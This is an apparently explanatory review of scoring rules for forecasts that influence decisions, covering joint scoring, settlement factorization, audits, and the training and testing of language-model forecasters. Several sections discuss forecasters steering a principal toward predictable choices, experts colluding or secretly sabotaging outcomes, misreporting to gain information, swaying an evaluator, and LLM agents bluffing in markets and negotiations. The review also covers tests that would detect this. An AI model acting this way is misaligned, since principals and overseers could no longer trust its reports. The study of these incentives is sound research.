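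Self-consistency doesn't make a forecast harmless either. In another example from Oesterheld and colleagues, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 for a bank run would each prove accurate. The exponential score above is highest for a report near 0.9, so it rewards the analyst for making a run very likely.

An alternative is to use a forecaster that ignores its own influence. It treats the probability resulting from its last report as fixed, and reports that probability next. If its first report were 0, the next ones would be 0.2, 0.28, 0.312 and so on, approaching 1/3. Some training methods for AI models work this way. But a score can't make a forecaster ignore influence it already knows about, and this process may still settle on a harmful forecast when several forecasts are self-consistent.

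### Traders who decide the outcome

A market reduces the influence of each forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if every trader has only a small effect on the price, the equilibrium price is close to self-consistent. But traders may also influence the event by acting on it. For example, the employees who know most about a product's launch date may also be able to delay it.

Chakraborty and Das, in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, model this with two people who bet on a result they will later decide. Alice and Bob will each rate an instructor up or down. A market opens at 0.5 and settles at the share of "up" ratings, which may be 0, 0.5 or 1. Alice trades first. Bob may trade after her, but if he doesn't, he rates honestly.

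If Alice raises the price, she will rate the instructor up regardless of her opinion, because a higher result pays her more, and Bob can predict this. In a logarithmic market, if she has moved the price no higher than 0.8, he does best by also rating up and moving the price to 1. If she goes above 0.8, he earns more by rating down and returning the price to 0.5. She therefore stops at 0.8. She makes 0.47b and he makes 0.22b, which add up to the most the sponsor can lose. Neither rating need reflect what the rater thinks of the instructor.

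If Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice instead moves the price to the result she expects. When she has no idea how he would rate honestly, she does this in a logarithmic market only if his chance of trading is below 20 per cent, and never in a market that uses the Brier score. Even when she does, the price is a forecast of ratings that include her own strategic one. A sponsor can protect the outcome by keeping most of the people who decide it out of the market, but then loses what they know.

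### Paying each expert her score minus her rival's

In the advertising example, an ordinary proper score gave the expert an incentive to steer the company from campaign A, with a 0.5 chance of success, to the more predictable campaign B, with a 0.25 chance. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, removes this incentive by using two experts who forecast at the same time. Each earns her own score minus the other's. If the company runs a campaign with chance p, an expert who reported r₁ for it, against a rival who reported r₂, expects to earn

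[G(p) − (r₁ − p)²] − [G(p) − (r₂ − p)²] = (r₂ − p)² − (r₁ − p)²

under the Brier score. G(p) was the term that made predictable campaigns attractive, and it cancels.

Suppose the company believes the higher of the two forecasts for each campaign, then runs the campaign that looks best. If both experts put A's chance at 0.2, the company runs B and each earns nothing. Either expert could do better by reporting 0.5 for A, because the company would run A and she would expect to win 0.09 from her rival. If one expert instead exaggerates B's chance to 0.6, the company runs B and she expects to lose 0.1225 to a truthful rival. In every equilibrium, the company runs A and both experts report 0.5 for it.

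Hudson proves this for any number of actions and outcomes, and shows that no other kind of symmetric score can do it. Unlike share-based pay, joint scoring doesn't require the principal to put a number on how good each outcome is. He doesn't have to take bad actions at random either. A forecast for an action he doesn't take may still be wrong, but a large error is risky for the expert who makes it. If B's true chance were 0.4 and one expert reported less than 0.3, her rival could profit by reporting just above 0.5 for B, which would make the company run B and expose the error. If the principal wants exact forecasts for several actions, he can choose at random among only the actions he finds acceptable.

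Whoever asks for the forecasts also has to describe the actions in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants without saying what she would order at each, so a forecast can still influence her choice of meal. Listing every dish would make the set of actions much larger, but she could search it by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, which would take about twenty comparisons for a million options.

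The proofs assume that both experts have the same beliefs. If one badly underestimates B, a better-informed rival can profit by exaggerating B's chance just enough to make the company run it, as the last trader in a decision market did. Two copies of one AI model have more similar beliefs than two human consultants do.

Collusion is a problem if the experts want something besides their scores. They can't both gain from the joint score, because one's gain is the other's loss. But if both would benefit from B, they can both report 0.6 for it and lose nothing, since their errors cancel. Either could win 0.1225 by reporting honestly instead, so they would need a way to enforce the agreement. Even honest experts earn nothing on average from the joint score, so the principal has to add a flat fee to persuade them to take part.

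In *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, an online discussion of the idea, a reader asked whether rivals might try to make the world less predictable. The reply was that this would also cancel out, since it would hurt both rivals equally. Secret sabotage does not cancel out. If an expert reports a probability of 0.1 for A and then secretly lowers A's probability to 0.1, she expects to win 0.16 from a rival who reported 0.5.

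Hudson tested joint scoring on neural networks that forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated principal. The training rewarded them for any influence on the principal's choice that improved their scores. Networks scored individually became more accurate about the actions the principal took but less accurate across all eight, and the principal's results stopped improving. When networks were scored jointly, both kinds of accuracy improved and the principal did better. Joint scoring also reduced steering in networks that had already learned it. The competing forecasters were always versions of a single network, with at most random differences between their forecasts, so the experiment provides little evidence about experts who have learned different things.

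### A second opinion on what to forecast

Joint scoring leaves the principal to decide which outcomes to ask about. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) extends joint scoring to this choice. In the paper's example, a company must decide whether to keep its old software or deploy a new version.

| Result | Value to the company | Chance with old software | Chance with new software |
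|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Meets target | 9 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Minor failure | 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Major failure | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The old software is worth 7.60 on average and the new version 7.45. Suppose the company asks only about success and failure, and treats the results within each group as equally likely. The new version then seems better, at 7.75 compared with 7.40, because the company can't see that most of the new version's failures would be major. If the company asks about minor and major failures separately, it correctly chooses the old software. Asking separately about the two kinds of success doesn't improve the decision.

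The company can't get exactly the detail it needs from one expert alone. If she earns most by giving as little detail as possible, she can leave out something important without the company noticing. If she earns more by adding detail, she will add it even when the company needs none.

The solution is to reward a second expert, the checker, for adding detail that changes the decision. The first expert, the proposer, offers a set of outcomes, which the checker may split further. Let s₁ be the simplicity of the proposer's set and s₂ the simplicity of the final set, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The proposer's score is 2s₁ − s₂, minus 4 if the checker's detail changes the decision. The checker's score is the negative of the proposer's.

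Suppose a set of two outcomes has a simplicity of 0.5, a set of three has 0.25 and a set of four has 0. If the proposer offers only success and failure, the checker splits failure in two, which changes the decision, and the proposer earns −3.25. If the proposer offers success, minor failure and major failure, the checker can't change the decision. Splitting success would lower the checker's earnings from −0.25 to −0.5, so she adds nothing, and the proposer earns 0.25. The proposer does best by offering the simplest set for which no further detail could change the decision.

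In another version, the proposer may reply with more detail, and she avoids the penalty if her reply restores the original decision. She then needs to offer only the simplest set that leads to the right decision. If the company keeps the old software by default, she can say nothing. Both versions assume that the experts share the same beliefs and know how the company decides. If the experts also have to supply the probabilities, the company can add a joint score for them.

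Hudson and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained one neural network, the judge, to identify digits from the pixels revealed to it, and another to choose which pixels to reveal. The second network alternated between the roles of proposer and checker, and received a higher reward for small selections and for additions that changed the judge's answer. After training, it revealed an average of 35 of the 784 pixels in an image, and the judge still identified 98.6 per cent of the digits.

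In theory, the decision should be accurate and no further detail should be able to change it. This second claim was tested by searching for up to 32 extra pixels that would shift the judge's probabilities by a quarter or more. Only 40.7 per cent of the selections passed this test and gave the same answer as the full image. Harsher penalties and a stricter definition of a changed decision raised the figure to 90.6 per cent, but the network then revealed 72 pixels instead of 31.

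In the other experiments, a language model saw a programming task and two attempted solutions, and wrote tests to help a judge choose the better one. Claude Opus 5 wrote nearly 14 tests on average when simply asked for tests. Insistent requests for brevity reduced this to just under two, but the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, then made more mistakes. Prompts that described the payments in the second-opinion game, or the kind of test set the game should produce, gave better results with fewer tests than ordinary prompts did. With one of these prompts, the model wrote 2.5 tests on average and the judge chose correctly 86 per cent of the time. The researchers ran only the proposer's turn, so the experiments show that a capable model can follow a description of the game, but they don't test the payments themselves.

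They did use the payments to train eight smaller models, with a copy of each model as its judge. On new tasks, six of the eight wrote fewer tests after training, and five of these drops were statistically significant. Granite 4.2 8B, for example, went from 5.2 tests to 2.5. The smallest model wrote more. The judge's accuracy fell for seven of the eight models, although only one of these drops was statistically significant, so some of the omitted tests may have helped the judge.

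### Keeping advice out of its own evaluation

Joint scoring assumes that the principal correctly records what happened, but in the software-contract example a persuasive bid could also sway the language model that judged the work. Della Penna's July 2026 remedy, settlement factorization, lets the company use every bid to choose a contractor. But the verdict that determines a contractor's pay must come from evidence other than her own report, such as hidden tests, system logs or the customer's acceptance of the work. Separate prompts for the decision and the verdict aren't enough if the evaluator still sees her report or a summary she wrote.

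Real evaluators may fall short of this, so Della Penna works out how much this reduces honesty. As before, L is the most an adviser's pay can vary with the verdict, here with her report and the decision held fixed. Imagine a reference evaluator that her report can't influence. Let ε be the largest difference, over all sets of verdicts, between the actual evaluator's probability of reaching a verdict in the set and the reference evaluator's.

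A difference of ε can at most move that much probability from the worst-paid verdict to the best-paid one, which changes expected pay by at most Lε. The actual evaluator may therefore pay an honest adviser up to Lε less than the reference would, and a dishonest one up to Lε more. If honesty was worth γ under the reference evaluator, it is still worth at least

γ − 2Lε

Suppose a contractor forecasts whether her work will pass or fail an evaluation, and earns $100 if the verdict matches her forecast. She believes the work has a 40 per cent chance of passing a fair evaluation. L is $100, and γ is $20, the difference between the $60 she would earn on average by honestly forecasting "fail" and the $40 she would earn by falsely forecasting "pass". The table shows what happens if the evaluator is too lenient regardless of her forecast.

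| Extra chance of a pass (ε) | Honest forecast earns | False forecast earns | Value of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60 | $40 | $20 |
| 0.05 | $55 | $45 | $10 |
| 0.10 | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| 0.15 | $45 | $55 | −$10 |

The value of honesty falls by 2Lε, so no smaller bound is correct. Half of this drop comes from the honest forecast earning less and half from the false one earning more. If the evaluator is fair except when she persuades it by saying "pass", the honest forecast still earns $60, and the value of honesty falls by only Lε.

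The contractor might also gain $500 from the decision that a false forecast leads to. If ε is 0.05, the company can outweigh this gain by multiplying its payments by more than 50, because honesty earns her $10 more than lying for each $100 at stake. If ε is 0.15, multiplying the payments by 50 adds another $500 to what she gains by lying, because her gain from the verdict grows with the payments. Raising the payments also fails if her gain from the decision grows with the company's budget.

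Random audits work differently, because they reduce ε. Suppose the company uses the reference evaluator in a share a of cases and the usual one in the rest. The difference between the actual and reference probabilities shrinks to (1 − a)ε, so honesty remains best if

γ > D + 2L(1 − a)ε

where D is her gain from the decision. If D is zero and ε is 0.15, the company has to audit more than a third of cases. If a normal verdict costs $5 and an audit $200, that comes to just over $70 per case. Auditing a quarter of cases would cost less but would still leave the contractor in the table better off lying. Her report also must not affect her chance of an audit. If the company audits only bids that look suspicious, she can write one that doesn't.

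The company can test for influence by swapping reports and comparing the verdicts, but this can't prove that ε is small. It can guarantee a limit by adding randomness to the evaluation, so that changing a report can't multiply the probability of any verdict by more than e^δ. This property, called differential privacy, keeps ε to at most 1 − e^(−δ), or about 0.095 when δ is 0.1. The randomness also makes verdicts less informative, which reduces γ.

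When nobody can check the result directly, the company can judge each adviser's report by comparing it with the others. Suppose eleven advisers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of being right about some fact, and the company follows the majority. If their pay depends only on whether the majority proves right, an adviser's report affects her own pay only when the other ten split evenly. This happens 2.6 per cent of the time, so honesty raises her expected pay by at most 2.6 per cent of the payment. If the company instead pays her for agreeing with the majority of the other ten, honesty raises it by 58 per cent of the payment. But this method works only if the others are honest, and it fails if one firm controls several of the advisers.

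### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it protects | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential score | A yes-or-no forecast that influences its own event | A known limit on that influence | Stakes that vary enormously between forecasts |
| Keeping deciders out of the market | The outcome and the price | The sponsor can identify them | The information they have |
| Joint scoring | The choice of action and the forecast for it | Experts with the same beliefs and no outside stake | Another expert and a flat fee |
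| Second opinion | The detail that a decision needs | The same, and experts who know how the principal decides | Another expert and extra decisions to compare |
| Settlement factorization | The evaluation label | Evidence that the adviser doesn't control | A separate evaluation for each adviser |
| Random audits | The evaluation label | A trustworthy audit and an unpredictable draw | Expensive checks in some cases |

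A principal can combine joint scoring with settlement factorization. Joint scoring gives experts an incentive to be honest, and factorization limits how much a compromised evaluator can weaken that incentive. Joint scoring alone doesn't correct an evaluator's bias. If that bias raises the recorded chance of success for campaign A from 0.5 to 0.65, both experts do best by reporting 0.65, and the company sees no disagreement that might alert it to the bias.

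## Judging AI systems that forecast and advise

Developers now use proper scores to train language models as well as to grade them, so the score shapes the model itself before it is used to reward any particular report.

### Training on scored forecasts

To train a forecaster, a developer gives the model a question about an event whose outcome is already known, along with news from before it happened. The model answers the same question several times, each time writing out some reasoning and a probability. A program scores each attempt and adjusts the model to make the reasoning in the better attempts more likely and the reasoning in the worse ones less likely.

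The usual method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each of the model's attempts with its other attempts at the same question. Suppose four attempts put the probability of a merger at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the merger goes ahead. Their Brier scores, where higher is better, are 0.36, 0.64, 0.84 and 0.96. GRPO subtracts the average, 0.70, so the four attempts count as −0.34, −0.06, +0.14 and +0.26.

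A single outcome is weak evidence of the right probability. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) gives the example of rolling a die. If the die lands on six, a forecast that gave six a probability of 100% scores higher than one that correctly gave it one in six. The correct forecast scores higher only on average over many questions.

To see how much this noise matters, Levy took school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75 and used each answer as the percentage chance of replacing it with 100 rather than 0. In one run, a small model trained on these replacements came closer to a model trained on the real answers, and in another it came closer to one rewarded only for the format of its answers. Later projects have successfully trained larger models on real outcomes, using thousands of questions.

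A model trained with a proper scoring rule doesn't necessarily aim for a high score, since the training program uses the score and the model may never see it. The model may instead have picked up habits that happened to score well, such as checking how often similar events occur. Either kind of model would do well on ordinary questions, but the two might behave differently once a report has consequences that it never had in training. A model that aims for a high total score would have a reason to report less accurately when doing so would gain it information, while a model with good habits might go on reporting what its evidence supports.

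### Learning to search

Much of the earlier training gave the model a fixed set of articles. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also trained the model to find its own articles. Their method, AlphaBet, has the model forecast each event on several dates before the outcome. On each date, the model can run calculations and search and read a news archive limited to articles published by then. The model then reports a probability for every possible outcome. It earns a Brier score and loses points for badly formatted answers.

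Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, on Forecast-Dojo, a replay of past events. The training data covered 1,028 events from Polymarket, which gave 3,965 combinations of event and date. They tested the model on events from March to May 2026, using held-out questions from Forecast-Dojo and questions from a separate benchmark, FutureX. The losses here are on Brier's original scale, from 0 to 2.

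| Forecaster | Brier loss, Forecast-Dojo | Brier loss, FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| Trained on several dates per event | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 0.497 |

The model's top answer was right on 50.5 per cent of Forecast-Dojo questions, up from 41.6 per cent, and on 57.9 per cent of FutureX questions, up from 51.3 per cent. Training on several dates instead of one helped most with early forecasts. It lowered the loss by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

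The crowd's forecasts on the same dates were still better. AlphaBet's average logarithmic score was 0.399 lower, the same gap as if it had always given the true outcome two thirds of the probability the crowd gave it.

### The information gap and the reporting gap

A forecaster can fall short because it missed some evidence or because it misjudged what it found. Suppose the articles a model has read support a probability of 0.6. The ones it missed would move a perfect reader to 0.8 or 0.4, with equal chances. The model reports 0.7. For a yes-or-no event, its expected loss exceeds that of a perfect reader with all the articles by

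½·(0.8 − 0.7)² + ½·(0.4 − 0.7)² = 0.05

If the model had reported 0.6, it would still have lost 0.04 by missing the other articles. Ye and colleagues call this loss the information gap, and it equals the value of the evidence the model didn't read. The remaining 0.01 is the reporting gap, (0.7 − 0.6)². Ye and colleagues prove that, on average, the two gaps add up to the full shortfall under any strictly proper score, provided the archive doesn't leak the outcome.

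The reporting gap compares a report with what the evidence supports, whereas the misreport cost compares it with what the forecaster believes. A model that misreads its articles but reports honestly can therefore have the same reporting gap as one that deliberately exaggerates.

Ye and colleagues swapped evidence between models to find out which gap the training had narrowed. They saved the articles the model had found before and after training, and gave each set to four models that couldn't search. Two of these, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no part in the training.

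| Reader | Loss with articles found before training | Loss with articles found after training | Loss with no articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.5-Air after training | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

Every reader did better with the articles found after training, by 0.011 to 0.016, so the trained model had found evidence that was useful to others as well as to itself. With the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. When each model read its own articles, the trained model's loss was 0.074 lower, and roughly four fifths of that difference came from better reporting. Some of the improvement in reporting has little to do with reading, because the trained model was also 0.035 better with no articles.

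Training a model only to report forecasts may weaken its search. Ye and colleagues rebuilt an earlier method, OpenForecaster, which trains a model on fixed sets of passages. When they gave the trained model search tools, it used them 8.3 times per forecast, while the untrained model used them 12.4 times. The trained model's loss fell to 0.583 on FutureX but rose to 0.765 on Forecast-Dojo.

### Scoring each date separately

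One version of AlphaBet keeps a notebook that it carries from one date to the next. It did slightly worse than the version without a notebook, with losses of 0.630 on Forecast-Dojo and 0.545 on FutureX. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because training rewards each date separately, so the model gets no reward for writing a note that improves a later forecast. For the same reason, training gives the model no explicit credit for accepting a worse score on one date to learn something useful for a later one.

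Misreporting wouldn't have helped the model, because the archive releases the same evidence whatever the model forecasts, like the fixed schedule in Pruss's theorem.

Ye and colleagues suggest two extensions: crediting notes for the later scores they improve, and letting the model divide one research budget between dates. A model trained this way might learn an honest way to trade accuracy now for information later. It could search less today, making today's forecast somewhat less accurate, and save its searches for a date when better evidence will be available.

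### How normalisation changes the target

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. AlphaBet leaves out the division. Dividing changes which probability the training rewards.

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.8, and half of a model's attempts report 0.7 while half report 0.9. Both are equally far from 0.8, so the training should favour neither. The table shows how the program treats an attempt that reported 0.9. Every sign is reversed for an attempt that reported 0.7.

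| Treatment of a 0.9 report | If the event happens (80%) | If it doesn't (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the group average | +0.04 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Also divide by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

Reporting 0.9 usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot. After the division, a small gain counts as much as a large loss, so training pushes the model towards 0.9.

For large groups of attempts, Ye and colleagues prove that the training acts as if the probability of each outcome k were proportional to

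q(k) / (σ(k) + ε)

where q(k) is the probability that the evidence supports and σ(k) is the standard deviation of the scores that the model's attempts would earn if k happened. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. In the example, the two outcomes have weights of 0.8/0.04 and 0.2/0.16, or 20 and 1.25, so the training acts as if the probability were 0.94. It rewards the right probability only when σ is the same for every outcome.

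The target moves as the model's reports change. The division made forecasts too extreme in the experiments, but it could make them too cautious in other cases. When Ye and colleagues trained the model with a logarithmic reward, its Brier loss was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. Its top answers were about equally accurate either way, so an evaluator who counted only correct answers would not have detected the higher loss.

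To avoid infinite penalties, the program treats any probability below 0.001 for the actual outcome as 0.001, which also makes the logarithmic reward improper. Someone who believes an event has a 0.0005 chance can then expect a slightly higher reward by reporting 0, because the penalty if the event happens is the same. AlphaBet's main runs used the Brier score, which needs no such limit.

### Five proper scores compared

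A forecaster with settled beliefs should report the same probability under every strictly proper score. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) asked in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* whether the choice of score matters while a model is still learning.

They trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions drawn from news events. Each question came with article summaries, so the model didn't need to search. Each copy trained for 200 steps, making eight attempts at every question, and the program didn't divide by the standard deviation. The copies differed only in the score used in training.

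Besides the logarithmic and Brier scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(r² + (1 − r)²). The other two scores come from the beta family, which lets the designer choose how much weight to give each of Schervish's umbrella thresholds. Beta(2,8) puts most of the weight on low thresholds, and Beta(8,8) puts it on thresholds near 0.5.

The researchers then tested each copy five times on 965 new questions. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Ranking is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. Tokens are the word fragments that a model writes in.

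| Training score | Brier loss | Logarithmic score | Calibration error | Ranking | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
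| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

For comparison, 28.5 per cent of the events happened, and someone who reported 0.285 every time would have had a Brier loss of 0.204.

The small differences in Brier loss may be due to chance. Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times with the logarithmic score and three times with the Brier score, changing only the random seed between repeats, and the Brier losses ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682. On average, the models trained on the logarithmic score had a slightly lower Brier loss than those trained on the Brier score.

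The scores differed more consistently in how they improved the forecasts. A statistical model separated bias (forecasts that are generally too high or too low), information (forecasts that follow the outcomes) and noise (variation unrelated to the outcomes). Training on the Brier score produced forecasts with more information, while training on the logarithmic score produced forecasts with less bias and noise. This difference held across the repeated runs. It could matter to users, because averaging many forecasts can remove noise but can't add missing information.

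During training, the copy with the longest answers generated about seven times as many tokens as the one with the shortest, so the comparison held the number of questions and attempts equal, but not the amount of computation. The reward didn't penalize tokens, and the copy with the longest answers had the highest loss of the five. The extra tokens are therefore weak evidence that some scores encouraged more research, which the theory of costly evidence predicts.

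### What live benchmarks measure

When researchers test a model on past events, its training data may already include the outcomes. Live benchmarks avoid this problem by using questions about events that haven't happened yet. ForecastBench compares models with human forecasters on such questions, and FutureX keeps adding questions as new events arise. Researchers must then wait for the outcomes, which can take years for a question about an election. Forecast-Dojo is faster because it replays old news day by day, but it depends on the archive's dates being right and on the model not having learned the outcomes in training.

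In all three, the forecast does not affect the event, the news the model will see or the questions it will get. A high ranking therefore shows skill at forecasting, but not what the model would do if a false forecast could bring it useful information.

### Whether agents seek useful evidence

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models ask for facts that matter. An agent must plan something, such as a delivery route or a nursing rota, from outdated records. A person, or a program simulating one, knows the missing facts and answers specific questions.

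In one task, a sweet factory chooses a blend of ingredients to maximise its profit. Once the agent knows everything else, learning the new price of glucose syrup would lower its estimate of the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leave the best blend unchanged. The new price of maltose does change the best blend, so only the question about maltose is worth asking, even though both prices affect the profit.

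For each fact, a program calculates how badly the safest plan could turn out if the agent doesn't know that fact. The researchers pair facts that change the best plan with similar-sounding ones that don't. Across 43 tasks, four models found 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 per cent of those that didn't. Their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58 to 98 per cent of tasks, compared with 5 to 28 per cent when they had all the facts at the start. So the models struggled mainly with finding the right facts, rather than planning with them.

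The model used to simulate the person also affected the results. After an agent submitted a bad plan, an ordinary language model in this role left out the correcting fact in 7 per cent of its replies, while real people left it out in 43 per cent. An evaluator who relies on a model that supplies the fact more often than people do may overestimate how well agents recover from poor questions.

Tang and colleagues limited the number of messages but didn't charge for questions, so the agents never had to decide whether an answer was worth the cost. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) includes a small test of that decision, in which the model qwen-plus chose which tools to acquire for 67 tasks, with a cost for each. It acquired too few, and its average payoffs in two versions of the test were 0.024 and −0.121, compared with 0.400 and 0.331 for a separate rule for deciding when to stop. The test used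 only one prompt, so a better one might have closed some of the gap.

### Whether agents bluff or bend advice

Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, had three language models trade in a market that used the logarithmic market scoring rule. Each model knew part of the answer to the question being traded. For example, the question might be whether a company's sales had exceeded a million in all three of its countries, with each model knowing the result for one country. Some prompts told the models to maximise their profit in the current round only, while others told them to maximise it over all rounds and consider how each trade would affect what the others believed. In a first wave of 1,772 markets, the choice of prompt made no detectable difference to the accuracy of the final price.

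The agents' messages looked more strategic than their results did. In 99 per cent of markets, their public comments were on average much shorter than their private notes and differed in content. This alone is weak evidence of bluffing, since a public comment can be short for other reasons. The agents revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even when the market lasted nine rounds. But they revealed no more than usual on their own last turns, when they had nothing to lose by being honest. Galanis concludes that they couldn't plan ahead.

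Galanis looked for deception in the messages rather than in the trades. The agents' pieces of evidence were independent before the outcome was known, so in theory an agent with another turn left should have waited. But in the two easier kinds of market, the more capable models kept prices close to what honest traders would have set. This suggests that they didn't wait, but the test isn't clean, because in a third of the planned market designs each agent had only one turn, and in half of them the prompt told it to ignore later rounds.

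*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports some evidence that language models bluff in bargaining. The models acted as buyers who knew privately whether their demand was high or low. High-demand buyers imitated low-demand ones at an average rate of 13.8 per cent per negotiation, while low-demand buyers imitated high-demand ones at a rate of 1.3 per cent. Buyers bluffed least when they were impatient, although in theory they should have bluffed most then. The agents seemed to know the tactic but not to adjust their use of it to how much it would earn them.

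Even less is known about advice. *The Point of No Return* (2026) describes a test in which a language model acts as a financial adviser on commission. The test counts the advice as deceptive if the model recommends the product with the highest commission, the lowest expected return and the highest volatility. But the prompt includes an instruction to maximise commissions, so a model that recommends this product may simply be following instructions.

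No published experiment seems to have put a language model in the position of the advertising expert, whose scored forecast decides which campaign the company runs and therefore which forecast anyone can check. No one seems to have tested whether a language model will misreport one forecast to get evidence for another, as the epidemiologist did. Hudson's forecasters learned to steer a principal, but they weren't language models.

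### Valuing advice that nobody can check

A proper scoring rule scores a forecast against an observed outcome. If no outcome will be observed, a person has to judge the advice instead, and that person may know less than the model that gave it. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) proposes a way to help the judge.

Simple ways of paying for useful information can go wrong. For example, a buyer thinks an event has a 0.1 chance of happening. A seller knows one fact that would raise her probability to 0.4 and another that would then lower it to 0.2. After hearing only the first fact, she thinks it improved her expected logarithmic score by 0.31. After hearing both, she thinks they improved it by only 0.04. If she pays according to these amounts, the seller will keep the second fact to himself.

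Their remedy builds on an earlier proposal called the Information Bazaar. Normally a buyer can't judge a piece of information without seeing it, and once she has seen it, she has no reason to pay. In the Bazaar, a language model inspects the information for her and passes on only what it buys. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh let this model consult the market, for example to check whether a claim leaves out something important. Another model inspects the answers and may consult the market in turn, up to a fixed number of levels.

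Information that the models buy at a deeper level must also reach the person making the original decision. Suppose she is choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. One seller warns that legumes are toxic, and another that rice is unhealthy. At the next level down, a third seller says that boiling removes the toxins. With this fact, she can choose the boiled legumes. If the system used it only to judge the two warnings and then discarded it, she would have to settle for the rice.

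Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that this method's expected value, calculated before anyone knows what the sellers will offer, is at least as high as that of any other method with the same rules about who may see what. The proof assumes that the inspecting models reason perfectly about probabilities. They have built a working server for such a market but report no experiments with it.

One way to train an advisory model is to have several copies of it, all with the same knowledge, speak in turn. After each contribution, a judge notes what she would do if she had to decide then. When no copy wants to add anything, she uses everything she has learned to assess how much each contribution improved her decision. She rewards each copy for that improvement, minus a charge for the information. If the first copy says something misleading, the second can earn a reward by correcting it. In equilibrium,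 the first copy gives advice that no other copy can profitably challenge, and the others stay silent.

The paper notes that the best advice may still lose. Suppose the first copy has a true reason to switch to an option that is better by 1. A second copy can easily cast doubt on that reason, and answering the doubt would use resources worth 100. That is far more than the switch would gain, so the first copy won't give the reason at all.

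The method also lets advisers supply much of the evidence the judge uses to set their pay, which Della Penna's settlement factorization tries to prevent. A proper score is safer if somebody will eventually record the result independently. For that case, Della Penna also describes a score that pays an adviser what the recommended action would have been worth given the recorded result, whether or not anyone followed the advice. This score requires a record that shows how the recommended action would have turned out.

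### Telling an information trade from a mistake

To find out why a model made an inaccurate forecast, an evaluator needs to keep the evidence the same and change the forecast's consequences. The tests below are inferences from the theory, except where a named study has run them.

Suppose an AI agent takes the epidemiologist's place. It has evidence that supports a 0.45 chance of a bad flu season but reports 0.5, the level at which the agency will run the vaccine trial. The agent might have misread the evidence, it might want the trial's result for its January forecast, or it might gain something else from a high forecast, for instance because its operator sells flu medicine. The evaluator can change the task in ways that affect these motives differently.

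| Change to the task | Honest mistake | Information trade | Gain from the report itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency runs the trial whatever the agent reports | Still 0.5 | Back to 0.45 | Still 0.5 |
| The agency keeps the trial's result from the agent | Still 0.5 | Back to 0.45 | Still 0.5 |
| The agent can openly ask for the trial and get it | Still 0.5 | Back to 0.45 | Still 0.5 |
| Both forecasts earn 100 times as much | Still 0.5 | Still 0.5 | Closer to 0.45 |

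Keeping the result secret also checks for a subtler mistake, in which the agent's estimate drifts towards the agency's threshold of 0.5. An agent making this mistake would still report 0.5 when it had nothing to learn.

The evaluator has to ask each version repeatedly, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If the answers have a standard deviation of 0.1, the evaluator needs about 63 answers per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.05. A bigger reward for misreporting would make the shift easier to detect. For instance, the agency could set the threshold at 0.7 when the evidence supports 0.45.

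An evaluator could test whether an agent distorts forecasts to steer a decision by simulating the two advertising campaigns, with evidence that supports forecasts of 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B. The agent would earn a Brier score only for the campaign the company runs in the first version of the test, and for both campaigns in the second. An agent that forecasts 0.2 for A only in the first version is probably steering the company towards B, the more predictable campaign. Steering would raise the agent's expected score on the current decision, whereas an information trade would lower it.

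To test whether an audience affects an agent's forecasts, the evaluator could compare a private forecast with one that other traders see before the agent trades again. Galanis's markets allow a version of this comparison, because the first trader has one turn in a three-round market and two in a six-round market. If agents hold back to profit later, their first trades should reveal less in the longer market.

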